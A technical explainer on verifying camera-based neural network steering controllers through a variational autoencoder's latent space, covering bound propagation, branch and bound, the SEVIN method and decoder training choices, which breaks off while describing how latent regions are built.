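# Verifying neural network controllers through the latent space of a variational autoencoder

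## Why controllers that read images are hard to verify

A neural network controller is a neural network whose output controls a machine. In a car that steers itself along a lane, for example, the controller receives one frame from a front-facing camera and returns one number, the steering value, which is negative for left, positive for right, and close to zero for straight ahead. The network computes this number using only arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. To set the weights, engineers collect frames along with the steering value that a driver or an autopilot chose for each, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the recorded values.

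Nobody writes down a rule for steering, so there is no rule to check the network against. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that a program can be proved to compute factorials correctly because factorials have a definition, whereas recognising a cat and driving well do not. One can still prove narrower properties that any acceptable network should have, such as "on a left bend, the steering value is negative". Engineers can test such a property on many frames, but the input space is effectively infinite, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on an input outside it. Formal verification aims instead to prove that the property holds for every input in a set.

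### The verification question

Write F for the controller, X for a set of images and A for a set of acceptable actions. The specification, meaning the statement to be proved, then has the form:

for every x in X, F(x) lies in A.

An image in X for which F returns an action outside A is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the specification. The left-bend property comes from *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025), whose method, SEVIN, is the main example from here on. In its example, X is the set of left-turn images and A is the set of steering values that turn the car left. Since F returns one number and A is an interval, the specification holds exactly when the smallest and largest values of F on X both lie in A.

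Most verification papers take X to be a ball around a single image x₀, that is, all images x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ for some small δ. The specification is then a robustness property, meaning that small changes to x₀ must not push the action out of A. The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest difference in any single pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the ball contains every image in which each pixel differs from its counterpart in x₀ by at most 0.1, and each pixel may change independently of its neighbours. Proving robustness over such balls is called pixel-level robustness verification.

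### What a verifier can and cannot promise

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three answers about the specified property: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false for the given network and input set. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated.

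Definitions of soundness vary slightly between papers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) counts a verifier as sound only if its counterexamples are genuine too. Under the looser definition, a sound but incomplete verifier may return "violated" for a property that holds, because its estimate of the possible outputs was too wide. A "violated" result is therefore somewhat doubtful until the tool also provides a counterexample that anyone can check by running it through the network.

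People use incomplete verifiers because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU has two phases, off (output zero) and on (output equal to input). Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and image networks have many thousands of neurons, so practical verifiers start with a method that needs less computation.

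### Bound propagation

Bound propagation takes little computation. It finds guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's outputs by carrying limits through it layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, stores one interval per neuron. For a weighted sum, it adds the smallest possible contributions to get the lower limit and the largest possible ones to get the upper limit. In Albarghouthi's example, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3], so the result lies in [2, 5]. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the interval, which is valid because ReLU never decreases.

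The interval at each step contains all the true values, so the final interval does too, and the method is sound. But the final interval can be much wider than the true range. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x ranges over [−1, 1], so does −x. Both ReLUs then produce [0, 1], and their sum produces [0, 2], although the true range is only [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require both ReLUs to equal 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Intervals cannot exclude this case because they record each neuron's range but not how the neurons depend on one another.

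Splitting the input at 0 repairs the damage:

| Input interval | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Computed sum | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

On each half, one of the two ReLUs always outputs zero. The two outputs therefore no longer depend on each other, and the intervals are exact.

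Writing the absolute value as a different ReLU network does not avoid the problem. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier theorem that no ReLU network for this function gives exact intervals on every input range. The flaw is not limited to the absolute value. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points on a line, interval analysis cannot prove at least one true robustness property of those points.

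Linear relaxation is the standard improvement. Instead of two constants, the verifier keeps two straight lines for each neuron, one below its output and one above, written as functions of the inputs. Weighted sums of lines are again lines, so the linear parts of the network cost no precision at all. The trouble sits in the unstable neurons, those whose input v has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above it. For these the verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with

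αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where α is any slope between 0 and 1 that the verifier cares to pick. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. In the absolute-value network both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, because the x terms cancel. With α = 0 for both neurons the lower lines add up to 0. The relaxation therefore finds the true range [0, 1] without any split, since the lines remember that both neurons depend on the same x.

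This does not carry over to harder functions. Baader and colleagues show that even for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, no ReLU network is exact under the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. Large input sets also make the relaxation looser. The gap between the upper line and the true curve is widest at v = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). That is one half for the interval [−1, 1], and it doubles when the interval doubles. Each gap widens the limits on the next layer, which makes more neurons unstable and their gaps wider. In a deep network, the final limits can be too loose to decide anything.

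### Branch and bound

When the limits are inconclusive, verifiers split the problem and try again on the parts. The specification can be written as a single function g that is non-negative exactly where the property holds. For "the absolute value of x is at most 1.5", g is 1.5 minus the network's output. The algorithm, as Boetius and colleagues describe it, keeps a list of input boxes that starts with the whole input set. It takes a box from the list and computes limits on g there. If the lower limit is at least zero, the property holds throughout the box, and the box leaves the list. If the upper limit is below zero, every point in the box is a counterexample, and the search stops. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in two and puts both halves back. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved for the whole input set.

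On [−1, 1], interval bounds place g between −0.5 and 1.5, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Splitting the interval at 0 gives bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 on each half, so the algorithm removes both halves from its list and the property is proved. If the constant 1.5 in g is replaced by 0.8, the property becomes false. Repeated halving towards the right-hand end then reaches the box [0.875, 1], where g lies between −0.2 and −0.075, so every point in the box is a counterexample.

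Combined with interval arithmetic, this halving of inputs is already a complete method, given enough time. For images it would take far too long, because cutting every pixel range of a 5,120-pixel frame once would produce 2⁵¹²⁰ boxes, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually split on an unstable neuron instead. They treat "input negative" and "input positive" as two subproblems, in each of which that neuron is linear and contributes no gap. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient than cutting the input when there are many inputs. In the absolute-value network, however, the combination "both neurons on" can occur only at x = 0, and in larger networks many combinations cannot occur at all. *Fast and Complete* (2020) shows that branch and bound over neurons can lose its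 completeness unless the method that computes the limits also checks whether a combination is possible.

Parameshwaran and Wang use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

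### What images add

All of these methods require someone to supply the set X, which is easy for some controllers. A much-studied collision-avoidance network for aircraft takes a few quantities as input, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of the two aircraft. Albarghouthi quotes one of its specifications, in which three inequalities define X: the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. For every input in X, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

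Camera frames are hard to handle this way for two reasons, and the first is their size. After Parameshwaran and Wang shrink their frames to 80 by 64 pixels and remove the colour, each frame still gives the network 5,120 inputs. Each pixel that may vary widens the limits on the first layer, which leads to the effects described above.

The other obstacle is worse, because faster computers would not remove it. No formula describes the set of images that a camera can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a braking system that should recognise every image showing a car five metres ahead. This requirement cannot yet be stated mathematically, because the pixels depend on the make of the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and nobody can list the arrays of numbers that qualify. *Verification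 of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of images that a system might meet.

The obvious substitutes for X all have problems. A set of recorded frames is finite, so checking the controller on it is only testing. The set of all 5,120-pixel arrays is easy to define but consists almost entirely of noise, where the car's steering doesn't matter. Pixel-level robustness verification uses balls around recorded frames, but these don't match the images a camera produces. With δ = 0.1, a ball includes frames with faint static over every pixel, which a working camera hardly ever delivers. It leaves out the same stretch of road seen from half a metre further left, because moving a white line by a few pixels changes those pixels by far more than 0.1. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that specification is harder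 than verification, which seems right for image controllers.

### Autoencoders and the variational autoencoder

A network might be able to learn the set of road images even if no one can write it down. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together for roughly this purpose. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short vector z, called the latent code. The decoder D turns the code back into an image, and training pushes D(E(x)) towards x. SEVIN's decoder reconstructs each image from a latent code of only eight numbers, so the encoder must use them for whatever differs most between frames. On a lane track, that is mainly the position of the lane markings.

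Training an ordinary autoencoder does not control where the codes end up. They may lie in scattered clumps, and a code from the space between clumps may decode to an image that does not look like a road. This hardly matters in compression, but it is a problem for verification because a verifier checks every code in a region, including those between clumps.

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each image x to a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z, rather than to a single code. A mean and a spread for each latent variable typically describe this distribution. The decoder defines p(x|z), the probability of an image given a code. The designer also chooses a prior p(z), the distribution that the codes should follow overall, which is commonly a bell curve centred on zero in every latent variable.

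Ideally, training would make the recorded images as probable as possible under the model, which means raising log p(x) for each of them. But p(x) is an integral over all possible codes, and for a neural decoder there is no practical way to compute it. Training works on a substitute, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here E[…] is the average over codes z drawn from q(z|x), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. log p(x) equals the ELBO plus KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of codes for the image x. The KL term in this sum is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x), which gives it its name. Increasing the ELBO raises this bound on log p(x), the quantity one wants to maximize.

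The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is higher the more closely the decoder reproduces the original image. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width around D(z), this term is, up to constants, the negative of the squared pixel error. The divergence term keeps the codes close to the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, each latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the divergence. This contribution is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows when the encoder moves μ far from 0 or shrinks σ towards 0.

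The ELBO's reconstruction term alone would favour giving each image its own tiny region of the latent space, while the divergence term alone would favour an encoder that ignores the image. With both terms, each image occupies a small cloud of codes that overlaps neighbouring clouds. The decoder has to return sensible images throughout these clouds, so nearby codes tend to decode to similar images. This isn't guaranteed everywhere, because the ELBO is an average over training images and can be good even if the decoder performs badly in some part of the latent space.

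### The idea of the method

Join the decoder to the controller, so that the decoded image becomes the controller's input. The result is the composed network

H(z) = F(D(z)),

which maps a latent code straight to a steering value. Choose a latent region C, for instance one that surrounds the codes of right-turn images, and give the verifier the specification "for every z in C, H(z) lies in A". Since H is itself a neural network, existing verifiers can take it as it stands, provided they support its layers. A proof shows that the controller acts acceptably on every image that the decoder can produce from C.

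There are now eight inputs instead of 5,120, and halving each of them once gives 256 boxes. The set of images also now has an exact definition: D(C), every image the decoder produces from C. But the verifier provides no evidence about whether these decoded images resemble what a real camera delivers.

Before VAEs were used in this role, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) put a different kind of learned image generator in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, they obtained guarantees over the images that this generator approximates and suggested trying VAEs next.

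### One decision or a whole drive

The specifications so far cover a single decision, in which the controller takes one image and outputs one action. A car makes many decisions in a row, and each changes what the camera sees next. This feedback loop between controller, vehicle and camera is called the closed loop, and good individual decisions do not guarantee that it behaves well.

Suppose the car is s metres to the right of the lane's centre, and each action a moves it a metres to the right. A controller that picks a = −3s always steers towards the centre, so it satisfies a specification on the steering direction at every offset. But each action overshoots the centre and doubles the car's distance from it. If the car starts at an offset of 0.1 metres, its next offsets are −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6 metres. If it has 1.5 metres to spare on each side, it leaves the lane at the fourth step.

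To verify the loop one needs a model of it. In the form that Cai and colleagues use, with the letters changed to match the ones above, it reads

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, F(P(sₖ, eₖ))).

Here sₖ is the vehicle's state at step k (such as its position and heading), eₖ is everything else that affects the picture, P is the camera, F the controller and f the law of motion. The reachable set Rₖ contains every state the system can be in at step k, given any starting state in R₀ and any sequence of values of eₖ. The system is safe up to step k if none of the sets R₀, …, Rₖ contains an unsafe state. This definition of safety involves positions and distances, which are usually much easier to express as inequalities than pixels are.

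Verifiers can rarely compute Rₖ exactly, so they compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, the proof holds. If it doesn't, Rₖ itself may still avoid them. Interval arithmetic can make the larger set looser at every step. For example, if the toy car uses the controller a = −0.5s and starts anywhere within 0.1 metres of the centre, the true reachable set halves at every step. Interval arithmetic that treats s and a as unrelated adds [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.05, 0.05] and gets [−0.15, 0.15], so its set grows by half at every step. After seven steps, that set extends 1.7 metres to either side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

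Parameshwaran and Wang verify single decisions and leave the vehicle's motion to future work. Katz and Corso's group, like Cai and colleagues, verifies the closed loop and replaces P with a learned generator.

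## Training the autoencoder

A proof about the composed network covers only images that the decoder can generate, so if the decoder never learns to generate images of sharp bends, no later step will test the controller on them.

### From the simulator to the training set

Parameshwaran and Wang collect their frames in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its autopilot drives a car around a custom single-lane track while the simulator stores each colour frame from the front camera with the steering value at that moment. They reduce every frame to 80 by 64 grayscale pixels and crop out most of everything except the lane markings. They train the autoencoder and the controllers on a random 70 per cent of the frames and validate them on the rest.

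The random split probably makes the autoencoder seem more accurate than it is. Consecutive frames of one drive look almost the same, so nearly every validation frame has a close neighbour among the training frames. A low validation error therefore mostly shows that the network can interpolate. Holding out a whole stretch of track would be a harder test.

The cropping is easier to defend. *World Models* (2018), which trained VAEs on video game frames, reports that one VAE reproduced an irrelevant brick pattern on the side walls, while another failed to reproduce road tiles that a racing car needed. An autoencoder trained only on images gets no information about which pixels matter for the task. Cropping by hand supplies some of that information and makes frames with different steering values easier to separate in the latent space. However, any proof then applies only to cropped frames. Other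 cars, pedestrians and traffic cones never appear in the training set, so the proof does not cover them. This matters little on an empty track, but on a public road it would exclude much of what makes driving hard.

### The Gaussian-mixture prior

Instead of a single bell curve, SEVIN's prior is a weighted sum of K = 16 Gaussians over eight latent variables:

p(z) = s₁N(z | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + s₁₆N(z | μ₁₆, Σ₁₆),

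where the weights s₁, …, s₁₆ add up to 1. For each frame the encoder returns a mean, a log-variance and a weight for every component in every latent dimension, which makes 3 × 16 × 8 = 384 numbers.

Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues (2016) argue for a mixture of Gaussians in *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it fits badly when the data fall into groups. Driving frames fall into rough groups (left bends, right bends, straights), and SEVIN later builds its latent regions around such groups.

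Dilokthanakul and colleagues found that the clusters in their mixture tended to merge. On 10,000 points drawn from the arcs of five circles, training combined all five groups into one large cluster, because one divergence term is smallest when the clusters overlap completely. They fixed this by holding that term's contribution to the loss constant until the term passed a threshold, which gave the clusters time to spread out first. But if the clusters do stay apart, the latent space again has gaps, like those between an ordinary autoencoder's clumps of codes. Steering also varies continuously from hard left to hard right, so sixteen clusters may not describe a lane track any better than one broad cluster, and Parameshwaran and Wang do not compare the two.

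Their loss, which training minimises, is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + β Σₖ KL(q(z|x, k) ‖ p(z, k)),

where x̂ is the reconstructed frame, MSE is the mean squared pixel error and the sum runs over the sixteen components. They credit this loss to Dilokthanakul and colleagues, but the objective in that paper has four terms, and it weights each component's divergence by the probability that the image belongs to that component. SEVIN's formula has no such weights. If the code follows the formula, a left-bend frame pays as much for deviating from a right-bend component as for deviating from its own.

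### What β = 0.01 means

The factor β weights the divergence term against the reconstruction term. Increasing it favours orderly latent codes over sharp images. SEVIN uses β = 0.01, but whether this small value pulls the codes only weakly towards the prior depends on an implementation detail.

Suppose the decoder assumes that each pixel carries Gaussian noise of variance τ². Up to constants, the negative ELBO is then the summed squared error divided by 2τ², plus the divergence. Multiplying by 2τ² gives

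summed squared error + 2τ² · KL,

so β plays the part of 2τ². Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, point out this correspondence between β and the assumed noise. If SEVIN's code sums the squared error over pixels, β = 0.01 means τ² = 0.005, or noise of about 0.07 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If it averages over the 5,120 pixels, as the name MSE suggests, the reconstruction term is 5,120 times weaker. Then τ² = 25.6, which is noise of about 5 on the same scale.

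The assumed noise variance, τ², determines which features of the image the code keeps. For a linear decoder, Lucas and colleagues show that the best solution scales each principal direction of the data by √(κ − τ²), where κ is the variance of the data along that direction. Directions with κ below τ² drop out because the assumed noise already accounts for their variance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks and find that the whole code becomes uninformative once τ² exceeds the largest κ. They put this threshold at 23.78 for their preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 and at 22.15 for Fashion-MNIST, two standard collections of small images.

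A τ² of 25.6 would lie above both thresholds. This comparison is only approximate, because the threshold depends on image size and pixel scaling, and the theory assumes a single Gaussian prior. SEVIN's latent codes also cluster visibly by steering action, so its encoder did not collapse completely. But anyone who copies the value 0.01 should first check whether the implementation sums or averages.

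### How many latent dimensions

Verification is easier with fewer latent dimensions, but with too few, the decoder has to reconstruct different road scenes from nearly the same code and blurs them together. Eight dimensions seem ample for cropped frames of an empty lane, where most of the variation comes from the car's offset, its heading and the curve of the road.

Choosing too many latent dimensions harms image quality less than choosing too few, since a VAE tends to switch off dimensions it does not need. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), the divergence term pushes dimensions with a weak signal to the prior's spread of σ = 1, while those with a strong signal stay active. In a plain VAE, however, signal strength depends on how much a dimension affects the pixels. The far end of a lane marking, where a coming bend first shows, covers very few pixels, so the dimension that encodes it could be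 among the first switched off.

### Decoder layers that a verifier can bound

Every layer of the decoder becomes a layer of the network under verification. SEVIN's decoder consists of transposed convolutions, which enlarge a small grid of numbers into an image, with batch normalisation, ReLU and dropout, and it ends in a sigmoid that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. A linear relaxation loses precision at the ReLUs and the sigmoid. It represents the other layers exactly, because a transposed convolution is a weighted sum and, once training is over, batch normalisation is a fixed scaling and shift and dropout does nothing.

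The sigmoid is a debatable choice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists it among the functions that α,β-CROWN can bound, and the tool can also branch on nonlinearities other than ReLU. But with 5,120 sigmoids in the middle of the composed network, fixing the phase of every ReLU no longer makes the network linear. A clamp that cuts values off at 0 and 1 avoids this problem because it equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). During training, however, a pixel outside that range receives no gradient, so it can get stuck at black or white.

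According to *Simpler is better* (2022), transposed convolutions are also prone to checkerboard patterns and errors in fine detail. The paper instead enlarges the image by copying each pixel to its neighbours and then applies an ordinary 5-by-5 convolution. Copying is linear too, so a verifier loses no precision in that step. The change could matter for the proof, since a controller may react to a faint checkerboard that no camera would produce.

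### A separate autoencoder for each disturbance

To cover poor lighting and motion, Parameshwaran and Wang alter the recorded frames and train further VAEs on them:

| Disturbance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, relative to the original | 80–120% | 60–140% | 50–150% |
| Vertical motion blur, kernel size in pixels | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |

Each training set combines the altered frames with the clean ones. An altered frame keeps its steering value, since the road has not changed. The full scheme needs seven autoencoders, one for the clean set and one for each of the two disturbances at each of three levels.

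A change in brightness affects all the pixels together, unlike the independent changes in a pixel-level ball, and the VAE can encode it as one more feature of the frame. Clean and blurred frames form distinct groups in a two-dimensional plot of the latent codes.

Training a new VAE for every level makes the results harder to compare. If a controller passes at one brightness level and fails at the next, the failure might come from a worse decoder rather than the change in brightness. One VAE trained on the widest range, with smaller latent regions for the milder levels, would separate the two causes, but it would need to fit more variation into its eight dimensions. None of the seven training sets contains frames that are both dark and blurred. A blur kernel of one pixel leaves a frame unchanged, so some of the frames counted as blurred in the mildest blur set are not blurred.

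### Pixel error is the wrong target

All these autoencoders learn to keep the average pixel error low, but verification requires the controller to respond to the decoded frame as it would to the real one.

If the far end of a lane marking covers 20 pixels of a 5,120-pixel frame, each 0.8 brighter than the road, erasing it adds 20 × 0.8² / 5,120 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error and may hide the next bend. Brightening the whole frame by 0.05 adds the same amount, 0.05² = 0.0025, although a driver would hardly notice the change.

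SEVIN's loss does not include the controller. Its proofs assume that reconstruction barely changes the steering value, but training encourages this only by lowering the pixel error. Cropping helps because a larger share of the remaining pixels matters for steering, but it does not distinguish the marking ahead from the one beside the car.

### Training the decoder against the controller

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the controller in the training loss and omits the encoder. The decoder generates a 96-by-96 grayscale image from physical quantities such as the speed and the distance to the car ahead, so the visible part of the vehicle's state takes the place of a learned latent code.

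The first part of their loss is a weighted squared error over pixels. To find the weights, they slide a small patch over each real image, blank out the pixels under it and record how much the controller's action changes. A pixel's saliency ψ is the average change over all patches that cover it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The squared error at that pixel is multiplied by w_l + (w_h − w_l)ψ, where w_l is a low weight for background and w_h is a high weight for pixels that affect the action.

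A control-consistency loss forms the second part. It compares the controller's actions on the decoded image x̂ and on the real image x:

L = weighted pixel error + λ‖F(x̂) − F(x)‖².

The target is F(x), the action the controller takes, rather than the correct action. If the controller outputs the wrong action for a real frame, the loss favors a decoded image that produces the same wrong action, so training does not remove the controller's mistakes from the behavior being verified.

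Geng and colleagues test the decoder on a braking car in CARLA and on three standard control exercises: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar) and controlling a pendulum. For comparison, they train a conditional GAN, an image generator that receives two random numbers along with the state. They measure tightness using the robustness of a 20-step run, which is non-negative exactly when the run satisfies its specification. The braking car must stop without a collision and at most 3.5 metres from the car ahead. If it stops at 2 metres, its robustness is 1.5, the smaller of the distances to the two limits. The verifier computes lower and upper bounds on robustness for each of ten boxes of starting states, and a narrow interval between the bounds makes it easier to decide whether the specification holds.

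| Benchmark | Image generator | Pixel error (MSE) | Mean action error | Drift from the real run | Robustness interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Conditional GAN | 0.0273 | 0.0641 | 5.49% | 0.963 |
| | Decoder, no control loss | 0.0019 | 0.0382 | 0.46% | 0.015 |
| | Full decoder | 0.0019 | 0.0136 | 0.80% | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | Conditional GAN | 0.0480 | 0.3109 | 3.52% | 0.322 |
| | Decoder, no control loss | 0.0023 | 0.2483 | 3.05% | 0.181 |
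| | Full decoder | 0.0029 | 0.0184 | 0.07% | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | Conditional GAN | 0.0076 | 0.0201 | 0.13% | 1.533 |
| | Decoder, no control loss | 0.0008 | 0.0176 | 0.12% | 0.812 |
| | Full decoder | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | 0.08% | 0.793 |
| Braking | Conditional GAN | 0.0254 | 0.1226 | 5.26% | 1.832 |
| | Decoder, no control loss | 0.0077 | 0.0259 | 5.28% | 0.568 |
| | Full decoder | 0.0080 | 0.0254 | 4.45% | 0.477 |

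The full decoder's robustness intervals are between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than the GAN's, and training without the control loss gives nearly all of that gain. Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to removing the random inputs, which a verifier must let vary over their whole range. This surely explains much of it, but the GAN is also trained differently, so the comparison cannot show that removing the random inputs is the only reason the images are better.

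MountainCar is the strongest evidence for training with action fidelity. Adding the control loss raised the pixel error slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but cut the action error from 0.248 to 0.018, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. Pixel error alone would have favored the decoder trained without the control loss, despite its much larger action error.

The driving benchmark gives weaker support. The control loss barely changed the action error and reduced the drift only from 5.28 to 4.45 per cent. In a second set of results, the decoder without control loss had a drift of 3.87 per cent, so this reduction is smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same setting.

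That second set comes from a sweep over the loss weight λ. For MountainCar it reads:

| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (× 10⁻³) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Action error | 0.249 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

Increasing λ to 0.1, the value that Geng and colleagues use throughout, gives most of the benefit. Beyond 1, the images get worse and the actions hardly improve. On the braking system, λ = 1 would have been better because it roughly halves the drift, from 3.87 to 1.92 per cent, and raises the pixel error only slightly.

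If λ is very large, the decoder learns to reproduce the controller's actions rather than the camera's images. Its images can then look nothing like the road and still lead the controller to the right action at the training points, but nothing ensures the right action between those points. Even a moderate λ makes the decoder specific to one controller. Parameshwaran and Wang verify two controllers with the same autoencoders. With a control loss, they would need a separate decoder for each controller or a loss that includes both.

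SEVIN could still adopt the control loss, because it does not require a physical state as input. Adding λ‖F(D(E(x))) − F(x)‖² to a VAE's loss would be a small change. SEVIN could less easily drop the latent code, since that works only where the state largely determines the image. Geng and colleagues expect trouble with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### What tight bounds cost

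The same decoder can give tight or useless bounds depending on how the verifier computes them. Geng and colleagues compared four methods on the same starting boxes. The first two are the interval and linear methods from the previous section. They used a fast mixed form of the linear method, which avoids a separate backward pass for every neuron in the large image layers. The third method, backward CROWN, makes those passes. The fourth, StarV, uses star sets, which describe a set of images by linear constraints on a few shared variables.

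| Method | Seconds per box | Interval, CartPole | Interval, Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.07–0.13 | 0.695 | 1.960 |
| Mixed linear relaxation | 0.8–1.9 | 0.013 | 0.624 |
| Backward CROWN | 53–98 | 0.010 | 0.231 |
| StarV | 149–894 | 0.010 | 0.205 |

They chose the mixed relaxation because covering a whole set of starting states takes thousands of calls. Intervals were too loose to work with any number of calls. On Pendulum, more than 68,000 calls using intervals certified nothing. Depending on the benchmark, an average of 67 to 78 per cent of the looseness comes from the decoder and controller rather than from the law of motion. In boxes one per cent as wide as the full starting set, the share is between 36 and 62 per cent. It rises to between 83 and 96 per cent in boxes ten times as wide.

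Smaller boxes therefore help, but how much depends on which way they are cut. Geng and colleagues try halving a box along each state variable, simulate a run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's actions along the two runs. They keep the cut with the largest total. If a box seems to contain both good and bad starting states, they instead cut it along the predicted border between them. On CartPole with four state variables, this action-guided splitting left 8.18 per cent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.88 per cent for halving every variable and 17.94 per cent for always halving the widest. The gain comes largely from the cart's velocity, which a single image doesn't show but which affects all later images. With only two state variables, the method does about as well as simpler rules, and on the four-variable braking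 system it still leaves 55.55 per cent undecided.

### Recognising a bad autoencoder

Blurred lane markings are the easiest fault to see, and they result from the squared error. Li and colleagues derive that the best output for a given code is the average of all the training images that might have produced it, weighted by how likely each is to have done so. If two frames whose markings are three pixels apart share a code, the decoder draws two half-bright lines. The controller has never been given such an image, and a verifier may report a violation there that has little relevance to real driving. The average error can stay low despite the blur, so it helps to measure the error on the lane pixels separately. The natural remedies to try are more latent dimensions or a smaller β.

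Collapsed latent dimensions don't show in the images, but they can be detected from the encoder's output. A common rule counts a dimension as active if the mean that the encoder assigns to each frame has a variance above 0.01 across the dataset. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compared this rule with a more carefully calibrated one on 180 trained models, and the two agreed on more than 99 per cent of dimensions. The rule could be misleading with a mixture prior, because a dimension may differ between clusters without encoding any of the variation within them.

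Fixing collapsed dimensions at a constant gives the verifier fewer inputs but may discard information. After rescaling, Clapham and colleagues could still read information such as the image's class from dimensions that every standard test counts as collapsed. A decoder and controller may or may not use so faint a signal, so the effect on the steering value is something to check before removing a dimension.

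The most direct test is to run the controller on each held-out frame and on its reconstruction, then compare the outputs, F(x) and F(D(E(x))). Averaging the differences over all frames can hide large errors, because the data may consist mostly of long straights, where almost any reconstruction gives the same steering value. The largest differences and the frames where the steering value changes sign are more informative. Even if the outputs match on every frame, the test covers only the latent codes of recorded frames.

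## Choosing the latent region and the property

Someone has to choose the boundary of the latent region for left bends, because training the autoencoder does not determine it. A region that is too small omits the unusual frames on which a controller is most likely to fail, while one that is too large includes codes whose images require a different action.

### How SEVIN builds a region

Parameshwaran and Wang start from the actions. They choose intervals of steering values, and for each interval Aᵢ they build a region Cᵢ:

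1. Encode the frames whose steering value lies in Aᵢ.
2. Compute the mean μ of these codes and keep only the codes z with ‖z − μ‖ ≤ 2σ, where σ is their standard deviation.
3. Take the convex hull of the kept codes z₁, …, zₙ, which is the set of all their weighted averages λ₁z₁ + … + λₙzₙ, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. An algorithm called Quickhull finds the codes that form the corners.
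4. Enlarge the hull by a distance ε in every direction. In symbols, this is the Minkowski sum Cᵢ ⊕ R = {z + r : z in Cᵢ, ‖r‖ ≤ ε}.

Their illustration uses steering values from 0.02 to 0.2, 1,000 codes and ε = 0.05.

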